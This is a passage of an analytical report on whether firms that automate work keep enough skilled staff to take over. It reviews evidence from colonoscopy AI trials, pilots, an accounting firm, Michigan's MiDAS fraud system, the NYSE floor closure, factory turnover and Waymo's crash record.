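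If the fall is real, it also affects how to read trials of the tools. In such trials, the same doctors often do both the assisted and unassisted examinations. In Poland, comparing the two kinds of examination over the same months would have suggested that the tool raised detection by about three percentage points (from 22.4% to 25.3%), even though detection had been higher before anyone used it. Zhou notes that the effect on any trial depends on whether the doctors in its comparison group had used AI before.

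### A trial in Norway that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

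The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. These differences could easily be due to chance. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. It was 36.3% afterwards, but the patients in that period were older, and after adjustment the rate was about the same as before the doctors had the tool.

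| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When the later unaided work took place | On days without AI, while they still used it on other days | After the AI had gone for good |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, judged by eye |
| Experienced doctors' unaided rate before AI | 28.4% of 795 patients | 28.3% of 1,075 patients |
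| Their unaided rate after exposure to AI | 22.4% of 648 patients | 27.2% of 1,045 patients |
| Odds of a find after, relative to before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Pedersen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a five-point rise while doctors were using AI, not a fall afterwards. With about 1,060 patients in each phase, their comparison of experienced doctors had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall like the Polish one, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. Their confidence interval, shown in the table, runs from a fall of five points to a rise of two. It overlaps with the Polish study's interval, and if the two studies counted comparable finds, a fall of between two and five points would fit both.

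The Polish and Norwegian results may not be comparable, because growths smaller than 5 mm counted in Poland but not in Norway. If doctors who get used to AI become less alert to very small growths, the Polish measure would fall and the Norwegian one would not. That would also fit the steady count of advanced adenomas in Poland. Both studies would then be right, and the loss would matter less to patients because small growths are less dangerous.

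Pedersen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after people stop using AI. This would reassure a hospital that gave up its tool permanently more than one whose tool fails for two days, because the second hospital's doctors would have been using AI until the day before the failure, as in Poland. The final phase in Norway covered about 170 examinations for each experienced doctor, spread over months, so a poor first week would not show in its average.

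The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool keep practising the skill it is meant to replace, so these doctors may have had little chance to lose that skill.

Natural improvement could hide a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors, who were on average almost two years into the study by the final phase. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The same problem affects a longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), which followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been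 good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed got better at it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points to results that the average detection rate did not show. Doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the patients may have differed, since the researchers matched them on known characteristics instead of assigning them at random. Either way, a count of how often staff find something may not show a decline in finding the most serious problems.

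The studies support planning for a modest drop in the performance of experienced staff at the start of an interruption. The drop is not large enough to justify ruling those staff out as a fallback, since even the lower Polish rate was about four-fifths of the earlier one. However, the automation in these studies was unusually mild. In all three countries, the doctors still carried out every examination by hand, and in Poland and Japan they did roughly half of them without AI. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much skill staff would keep after five years of only watching a system's output.

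### Pilots and recent practice

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how this had affected their flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with the automation on and with parts of it switched off. They counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

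The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build and update a picture of where they are and where they should be going, which he called "flat-out intellectual work."

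This finding partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade along with knowledge. It agrees with wider research that Gan and Gan cite, in which people who stop practising lose cognitive and precision skills faster than physical ones. If the same is true in offices, staff there would lose the skills they need to take over relatively quickly, because almost all the work that software takes over there is cognitive. But the simulator study measured pilots' performance at only one point in their careers, so it cannot show how much better they would have done before automation, or whether navigating without a map was always the harder task.

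In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far 126 randomly selected airline pilots strayed from the ideal path on a precision approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than time since flight school, total flying experience or experience on the same type of aircraft. Gan and Gan also cite an earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which found that manual handling was related to recent flying.

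The two results on physical skill can both be true. A pilot may stray further from the ideal path than a well-practised colleague without making an error serious enough to count in Casner and colleagues' test. Whether the difference matters depends on how much precision the situation requires.

Long-haul pilots are also out of practice partly because their flights are long. Even without autopilot, they would make fewer takeoffs and landings than short-haul pilots. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, either. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about practice than about automation, but practice is the factor an employer can control.

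If recent practice matters more than years in the job, a firm choosing fallback staff may do better to keep someone with five years' experience who did the work by hand last month than someone with 25 years' experience who hasn't done so recently. Firms usually judge experience by years in the job, so they would tend to keep the second person. That person may still be better at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, which a standard landing approach does not test.

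### An accounting firm that lost its software

Evidence from office work is much thinner. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm lost the software, it discovered that its staff, who had remained responsible for the results throughout, no longer understood the work well enough to do it properly.

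The researchers describe a loop in which reliance on the software made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing and their understanding faded, which made them rely on it more. Staff and managers did not necessarily notice, because the accounts were still correct. Colonoscopy clinics count the adenomas found, but most offices keep no comparable record of what people can do without the system, so an interruption may be the first test of their skill.

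This is one firm, and the researchers studied it because the problem had already come to light. The case shows that experienced staff can lose the ability to take over routine office work, but not how often this happens. The task was also rule-based accounting, which requires remembering particular procedures. Staff may lose less skill when the automated work calls for broad judgement that they still use elsewhere.

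### Skill that people never acquire

The staff at the accounting firm lost a skill they once had, but people who start their careers after automation may never acquire it. *The influence of training level* (Friedrich, 2021) cites a 1995 warning that pilots who begin on highly automated flight decks might not get the chance to develop much manual skill. A refresher course can restore a faded skill, but someone who never had it needs full training.

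Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 developers worked with a programming library they did not know, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Gan and Gan note that the outcome varied with how people used the AI. Because the developers were new to the library, the experiment measured how much they learned in one short session. It did not test whether experienced programmers forget how to debug, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of deskilling.

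*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments that comes closer to a sudden interruption. People recruited online solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already held the answers. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who lost the chatbot solved 57% of the last problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed more weak participants from the group without AI. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 participants, and the scores were closer, at 71% and 77%.

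People who had used the chatbot had probably missed some practice and were less willing to work through a hard problem, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the last problems, compared with 11% for the others, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so employees with a service to restore would probably try harder.

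How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, but the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. An employer that wants its staff to stay capable therefore has some reason to prefer tools that help them work out an answer over tools that just supply it.

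Training with AI can help people learn a skill that they later use without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did without AI after training, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The doctors trained with AI also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, possibly because they had learned to look carefully from the tool's frequent alerts.

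That result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because each group had only three doctors, and one unusually careful doctor could produce the whole difference. It does show that people can train with AI and still be able to work without it.

Ordinary performance records do not show a manager whether staff could do the work without the automated system. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors improved regardless of how long ago they had qualified. An editorial published with the study warned that the tool might act as a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until it was taken away. The study did not test unaided performance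 at the hospitals with the tool, and assisted detection would improve whether or not the editorial is right.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer veterans later

A firm that maintains its veterans' skills will still need to replace those veterans eventually. Today's veterans mostly learned by doing simpler work as juniors, and firms often automate that work first. If a firm then stops hiring juniors, it saves money immediately and sees no harm for years.

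Suppose a firm needs 30 veterans as its fallback. Each trains for six years and then works for another 20, so the firm needs 1.5 newly trained people a year to replace those who retire. If it stops hiring trainees, it still has 30 veterans for the next six years, because people it hired earlier are finishing their training. After that it loses 1.5 veterans a year. If it starts hiring again when it notices the first gap, the new trainees will take another six years to train, and by then it will be nine veterans short.

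The firm could hire veterans from other firms, unless those firms have also stopped training people. A firm may reasonably expect its competitors to keep training, which is the free-riding problem in economic models of general training. The shortage also matters less if the system has become so reliable by then that the firm needs fewer backup staff, or if better training methods shorten the six years. Both are possible, but a firm that relies on them is forecasting technology more than a decade ahead.

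Keeping trainees does not help much if they spend their time approving the system's output. They need to work through some cases by themselves and have someone tell them what they got wrong. This also takes veterans' time, so training future experts means that veterans get less of their own work done.

### Rules that require practice

Regulations in nuclear power and aviation set minimum levels of practice. Under the American rules, as Gan and Gan describe them, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90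 days.

The reactor rule gives an idea of what such a minimum costs. Seven eight-hour shifts are 56 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter. For a firm with 20 fallback staff, that share would cost a little over two full-time salaries. The actual cost could be lower, because staff still produce something while practising, or higher if they work much more slowly than the system.

A minimum number of shifts does not guarantee the right kind of practice. Most shifts at a reactor are uneventful, which is presumably why the rules also require emergency exercises. Three landings maintain a pilot's manual skills but do little for the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weaker. The main evidence for such rules is the link between recent practice and manual flying, which does not show how much practice is enough. Researchers have not compared accident rates with and without the rules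 in otherwise similar operations.

### Simulators and AI-free work

Simulators let people practise handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation combined with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that employers must check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases that people used to meet in routine work.

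Many offices could build something similar quite cheaply. A claims department, for example, could give its staff last year's difficult claims with the system's answers removed, then compare their decisions with what turned out to be correct. This would give staff practice and show how well they perform without the system. It would not reproduce the pressure of a real interruption, when many claims are waiting and much of the usual information is missing.

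The other common proposal is to switch the system off at planned times and have people do the work themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such sessions for colonoscopy, either with patients or in simulation, and recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. Similarly, Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes to get more landings.

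No trial has tested whether AI-free sessions preserve skill, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors there still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any hospital would set aside for practice. If AI caused the fall in their unaided detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. AI-free sessions might need something the Polish routine apparently lacked, such as a second doctor who checks for missed growths and reports them to the first.

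Having staff work on real cases without AI can also mean worse service for the people involved. If an AI tool helps find more adenomas, patients who come on a day when staff practice without it get a worse examination so that future patients are safer during an outage. One way to avoid this is to have staff finish each case alone, then show them the system's answer before any result reaches the patient or customer. This works well for documents and images, but a colonoscopy would have to be done twice.

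Whatever method a firm chooses, somebody has to check that staff are practising. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, on ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who relied on automation stayed proficient in manual flying. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. Yet aviation had recognised the problem, had simulators in every large airline and already required pilots to log their flights. A firm with none of these advantages should not assume that its veterans are staying in practice just because its continuity plan depends on them.

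## Natural experiments and workforce records

*Natural experiments* can help show whether customers or the public are worse off when experienced people are missing, which tests of unaided skill do not. Occasionally an outside event removes those people for a reason unrelated to their performance, and researchers can compare results with and without them. Because the absences are not randomly assigned, the findings are only as reliable as the researchers' evidence that nothing else changed at the same time. Personnel and case records allow similar comparisons, but differences in those records usually have more possible explanations.

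### An exchange without its floor

The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and ran on electronic trading alone for two months. It was the only one of 13 registered American exchanges that still used floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). About 80% of its trading volume was already electronic before the closure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

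Two groups work on the floor. *Floor brokers* trade for clients such as investment funds. *Designated market makers* must keep trading orderly in particular stocks, especially when the market opens, closes or becomes unstable. During the closure the brokers could not trade, but the market makers carried on remotely, so trading was not fully automated.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, estimated the floor's contribution with a *difference-in-differences* design. They compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in stocks on an exchange that had no floor to close, Nasdaq:

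effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose that when the pandemic arrived, trading costs rose from 0.10% to 0.25% of the share price for NYSE stocks and from 0.10% to 0.23% for similar Nasdaq stocks. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the estimated effect of the closure would be the whole NYSE rise of 0.15 percentage points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the Nasdaq rise of 0.13 points, which leaves an estimated effect of 0.02 points.

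One measure was the *spread*, the gap between the price at which a trader can buy a share and the price at which they can sell it. Money (2023) reported that the spread, as a proportion of the share price, rose by 11% relative to the other exchange. *Pricing errors*, the gaps between a share's price and the value that available information supports, grew by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo.

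These effects are modest. If the spread on a share is 2 cents, buying 1,000 shares and selling them again costs $20, and an 11% rise in the spread adds $2.20. Roesch told *Money* that the extra cost would fall mainly on institutions and others who trade often or in large amounts. The estimates leave out the cost of running the floor, so they cannot show whether the floor pays for itself.

Trading also continued during the closure, so there was no operational failure of the usual kind. For two months the automated system in effect served as the fallback for the people, at a somewhat higher cost to investors. A firm considering full automation could find that fairly reassuring.

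### Whether the pandemic explains the result

The pandemic closed the floor and threw the stock market into turmoil within the same few weeks. The exchange's own researchers compared the month before the closure, when share prices crashed, with the three and a half weeks after it, when they rebounded. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that the average spread widened. On its own, that finding doesn't show whether the spread widened because the floor closed or because the market changed.

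Difference-in-differences removes the effect of anything that hit both exchanges equally, such as general panic, but not of anything that hit NYSE companies harder. The NYSE lists many long-established companies, such as Boeing and General Motors, and in March 2020 investors may well have been less sure of an aircraft maker's value than of a software company's. Brogaard and colleagues compared matched stocks, according to Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, a summary of an early draft of their paper. Matching solves this problem only if the paired companies were about equally exposed to the pandemic.

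The reopening provides another check because the exchange brought people back in stages. According to the NYSE (2020), some floor brokers returned on 26 May, while the market makers stayed remote and the opening and closing auctions remained electronic. According to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020), some market makers returned on 17 June to trade by hand, although they could not yet accept spoken bids. If the pandemic were the real cause, there would be no obvious reason for trading to improve on the days when particular groups came back.

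Brogaard and colleagues used two partial reopenings, presumably those in May and June, to work out why the floor helped. An improvement in May would suggest that the brokers mattered, and one in June that the market makers' presence did. They concluded that people who deal with each other in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. In the University at Buffalo's account, Roesch added that clients can leave some decisions to a broker's judgement.

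If the explanation about information is right, the market makers lost some of their value just by working from somewhere else. A firm that keeps its veterans but moves them away from the operation may lose part of the benefit of keeping them. But the closure is only weak evidence for this, because the brokers were also absent.

At the end of 2006, the NYSE introduced its "Hybrid" market, which greatly expanded electronic trading and shrank the floor. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* used this change to test the floor's value, and found that trading costs and short-lived price swings increased as floor activity fell, though orders also went through faster. The increase in trading costs matches the direction of the 2020 results on spreads, which makes it harder to attribute those results to the pandemic alone.

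### Closing auctions improved without the brokers

At the end of each day the exchange runs an auction that sets every stock's closing price, which investment funds use to value their holdings. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that this auction worked better while the floor was closed.

They blame the floor brokers' privilege of entering or cancelling auction orders until ten seconds before the 4 pm close. Most traders had to submit theirs by 3:50. Until 3:55, the exchange left the brokers' orders out of the figures it published about the coming auction. Other investors therefore had to commit to their orders without knowing how much buying and selling was still to come.

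The closure stopped these late orders. The volume of orders matched by 3:55 pm rose from 56% of the final auction volume to 84%, so the published figures became a much better guide to the final result. The gap between the price indicated at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31%. Hu and Murphy measured these changes relative to Nasdaq, and all of them disappeared after the floor reopened on 26 May. The market makers were still working remotely then and the auctions were still electronic, so the brokers' orders are the most likely cause.

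This conflicts with Brogaard and colleagues' early draft, which, as quoted by Quantpedia, found that the floor helped most around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complex. Roesch has also said that auction quality fell without the floor. The conflict comes partly from different measures: Hu and Murphy looked mainly at how well the published figures predicted the auction's result, whereas the early draft looked at trading costs and price swings in the half-hours that contain the auctions. Without the floor, someone trading at 3:40 could have been worse off even though someone relying on the closing price was better off.

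Hu and Murphy also suggest how both results could be true. Some market-making firms have floor trading operations. The brokers' privileges in the auction may partly subsidise those firms, which in return keep spreads narrow during the day. The exchange had its own reason to protect the arrangement, since Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on late orders brought it an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018.

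Skilled people made the auction worse because they could change orders late and without others seeing. A firm that keeps experienced staff might get most of the benefit, and avoid some of the harm, by setting an earlier deadline for their changes and letting everyone affected see them.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS processed some cases without human review, while staff handled others, so software and people made the same kind of decision. The agency later reviewed both sets of cases.

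The agency reviewed an early batch of 22,427 automated fraud findings and decided that 20,965 of these people, or 93%, had not committed fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure made the system notorious. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) later gave an interim count for cases with some staff involvement, showing that the agency had reversed 47.5% of them.

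The final figures are lower. They appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Computer alone | With staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed in the early count | 93% of 22,427 | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| Reversed in the final count | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

If the final total includes the whole early automated batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings, so the 93% figure that people still quote came from an unusually bad batch. The agency also seems to have changed how it divided cases between the two columns. In May 2017 it counted roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, so some cases in the final automated total may have involved brief contact with staff.

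A reversal means that the agency withdrew its finding of fraud, not that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they should not have had but did not intend to cheat. The final count also excludes the 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

Being wrongly accused was still a serious harm. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that some people had their wages seized or lost their homes, and that in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. Meanwhile, the agency collected the penalties, and its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). This is an extreme case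 of the problem in the economic models where other people bear the harm, because the agency also gained from its errors, at least until the lawsuits and refunds.

### Which cases reached an investigator

Nobody assigned cases to staff or software at random, and the two groups of cases probably differed from the start. The gap between 85% and 44% is therefore weaker evidence for keeping people involved than it first appears.

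The software sent questionnaires to people it flagged for possible fraud. Failing to return one or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to an automatic finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals court decision. Someone who had moved house or no longer checked their account with the agency could therefore be found to have committed fraud by default. The cases handled by staff had included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If people who never replied went mostly into the automated group, that group would contain more findings with almost no evidence behind them, regardless of how investigators handled their own cases.

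The agency's figures could mean that investigators stopped most of the wrong accusations or none of them. Suppose both groups started with the same mix, in which 85 of every 100 suspected people were not fraudsters. If investigators upheld all 15 real frauds, and 44% of their fraud findings were wrong, they must have upheld about 12 false accusations and cleared the other 73 people, or about 86% of those wrongly accused. But the figures would look the same if investigators approved every case they received and 56 of every 100 people sent to them had committed fraud.

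Telling these possibilities apart would require a count of the people investigators cleared at the time. The agency's figures omit them because it reviewed only findings of fraud.

From August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings, and trained staff made every decision. Applying the same review to those later findings would have given a fairer comparison, because staff were by then handling all the cases rather than only some. The agency reports that judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all appeals in the year to September 2016. But that figure covers every kind of dispute, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so it is weak evidence of how accurately staff judged fraud.

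### Staff and software shared a faulty rule

Even on the favourable reading, investigators failed to catch about 9,900 wrong fraud findings. The agency's interim review lists reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals, and one reason accounts for 72% of them.

Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported them weekly. To compare the two, the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose their job and truthfully report no income for the other seven. Averaging would credit them with $500 in every week, so they would appear to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. The court's account, reproduced by vLex, describes a formula of this kind inside MiDAS. The federal labour department later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed such findings unless the employer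 could supply weekly figures.

This is a common-cause failure, because even a careful investigator who applied the agency's averaging rule would reach the same wrong answer as the software. Without the cases reversed for this reason, the staff group's reversal rate would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%.

Investigators could perhaps have caught more of the remaining errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant. In another 5%, the claimant had not been overpaid, which rules out fraud, and a careful reader of the file might have noticed this. In 7.5%, useful information had arrived after the decision, and nobody had reviewed it.

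The case is strong evidence against weak human review, meaning review by people who use the system's data, apply its rules and have no duty to ask the claimant anything more. A person had reviewed each of these findings, and nearly half were still wrong. The case is much weaker evidence about experienced staff, because the published figures do not separate experienced investigators from new ones. Experience would have helped with most of these errors only if it led someone to question the averaging rule. A designer with the authority to change that rule could have prevented about 4,900 wrong findings in the interim sample.

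### Workers who quit and devices that failed

The best evidence on losing experienced workers comes from *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020), which traced nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them. The devices were all the same premium product, built in a factory in China between September 2014 and June 2015. The study counted a device as failed if it needed repair or replacement within roughly the next four years, which makes this a measure of operational failure.

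The factory paid its workers once a month, and many waited for their pay before leaving. On average, 2.9% of a line's workers quit in the week before payday week, and 9.3% in the week after it. Devices built in the weeks after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than those built just before.

Lines that lose many workers might also build worse devices for some other reason, such as a bad supervisor who drives people away and tolerates sloppy work. The date of payday does not depend on the supervisor, so Moon and colleagues used it as an *instrumental variable*, an outside influence that changes turnover without being a result of conditions on the line. In its simplest form, the calculation is

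effect of turnover = rise in failures after payday / rise in turnover after payday

In the study, each additional percentage point of weekly turnover made failures 0.74% to 0.79% more common. At the usual turnover after payday, failures were 7.1% to 7.6% more common than if nobody had quit. Other ways of accounting for the factory's growing experience with the product lowered these estimates to between 5.1% and 5.8%. In those versions, failures fell by 0.7% to 0.8% a week as the factory learned, so turnover after a payday increased failures by about as much as seven weeks of learning reduced them.

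The method assumes that payday affects the devices only through people quitting. That could be wrong if, for example, the workers who stay are more tired or distracted after payday. Moon and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks after payday, and turnover was still associated with more failures. This held when they compared lines within the same week, which rules out a bad batch of components shared by all the lines. But the estimates were smaller, at 0.21% to 0.44% more failures for each percentage point of turnover, or 1.1% to 2.3% more at average turnover. Either something besides quitting adds to failures after payday, or losing many people at once does more harm per person than losing a few.

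The absolute size of the harm is unknown because the manufacturer allowed the researchers to publish only disguised failure rates. If 5% of devices would have failed without turnover, a typical line building 30,000 devices in a week after payday would have produced about 110 extra failures. That is small for one line, but the factory had up to 44 lines and a payday every month.

All of these devices had passed the factory's tests. A machine determined whether each unit passed, so the result did not depend on an inspector's judgement. Some flaws were too small for the tests to detect and mattered only after months of use. A slightly misplaced battery, for instance, can supply power unevenly and gradually damage the screen. The manufacturer monitored quality closely but had not noticed the connection with turnover. A firm that replaces experienced staff and then judges the result by its own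 acceptance tests could miss the same kind of decline.

### From quits to layoffs and automation

Moon and colleagues' study isolates the effect of workforce stability and does not test automation. When a worker quit, the factory hired a replacement who had to learn the job, and supervisors moved experienced workers to the most critical stations in the meantime. Failures could have risen because the newcomers were less skilled or because the reshuffling disrupted everyone, and the study cannot fully separate the two. A machine would not have to relearn the job every month, so the results could be used to argue for automating the line to protect it from turnover.

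The study is also about losing workers with only a few months' practice at a standardised task. An average of 5.1% left each week, which implies that people stayed for about 20 weeks. Losing someone with 20 years' knowledge of a plant might do more harm, because they are harder to replace, or less, if they were mainly useful in rare emergencies.

Almost all the departures were voluntary, because Chinese employers generally have to pay substantial severance to dismiss trained workers. A firm that lays people off chooses who goes and can try to keep its most capable staff. An early-retirement offer instead removes the longest-serving people, and those who accept may be the ones who can most easily find work elsewhere. Layoffs can also damage the work of remaining staff who are angry or looking for other jobs.

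Labour conflict may affect quality through that last route. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research on product reliability, including a 2004 study by Krueger and Mas of labour strife and defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres. Such a dispute can involve both inexperienced replacements and resentful staff, so it is a poor guide to what a firm would lose if experienced staff left on good terms. Moon and colleagues knew of no previous study that linked turnover itself to product reliability.

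An early-retirement offer with a fixed age limit would be a closer test of the decision automating firms face. A company with many similar sites could compare the change in outages after the offer at sites where many staff qualified with the change at sites where few did, using the same difference-in-differences method as the stock exchange study. If some sites had already automated the work and others had not, the comparison would also show whether automation makes losing veterans more or less harmful. The company would need several years of records, since the effects of lost experience may not appear until something unusual goes wrong.

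## Safety records of operations that cut or removed on-the-spot staff

The strongest evidence against keeping experienced staff on the spot comes from operations that removed them and then had fewer accidents. Driverless taxis have the largest such record. This evidence counts fully against keeping staff only if they really left, and in many "unstaffed" operations some of them moved to a control room and still do part of the job.

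### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

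The human benchmark starts with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers divide the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove there. They adjust for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

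| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate differs little between cities, but the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers built the benchmark. The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

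*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used its own benchmark to assess about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes might have met that test. This was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and injury crashes were 81% less common.

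Both studies found that Waymo had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but their figures differ. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used a wider urban area and did not add an estimate for unreported crashes, but they also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo. Even using the less favourable figure from each study, 0.67 for Waymo and 1.27 for people, Waymo's rate is 47% lower. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore looks secure, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 82%.

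Some of the reduction came from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, since 31 of the 64 crashed cars in the independent study were empty. But empty cars cannot explain why Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Newer cars are not the main explanation either, because in an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

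Deaths are too rare to judge separately. Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the rate in the independent study, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a comparison.

### Average drivers, professionals and safety drivers

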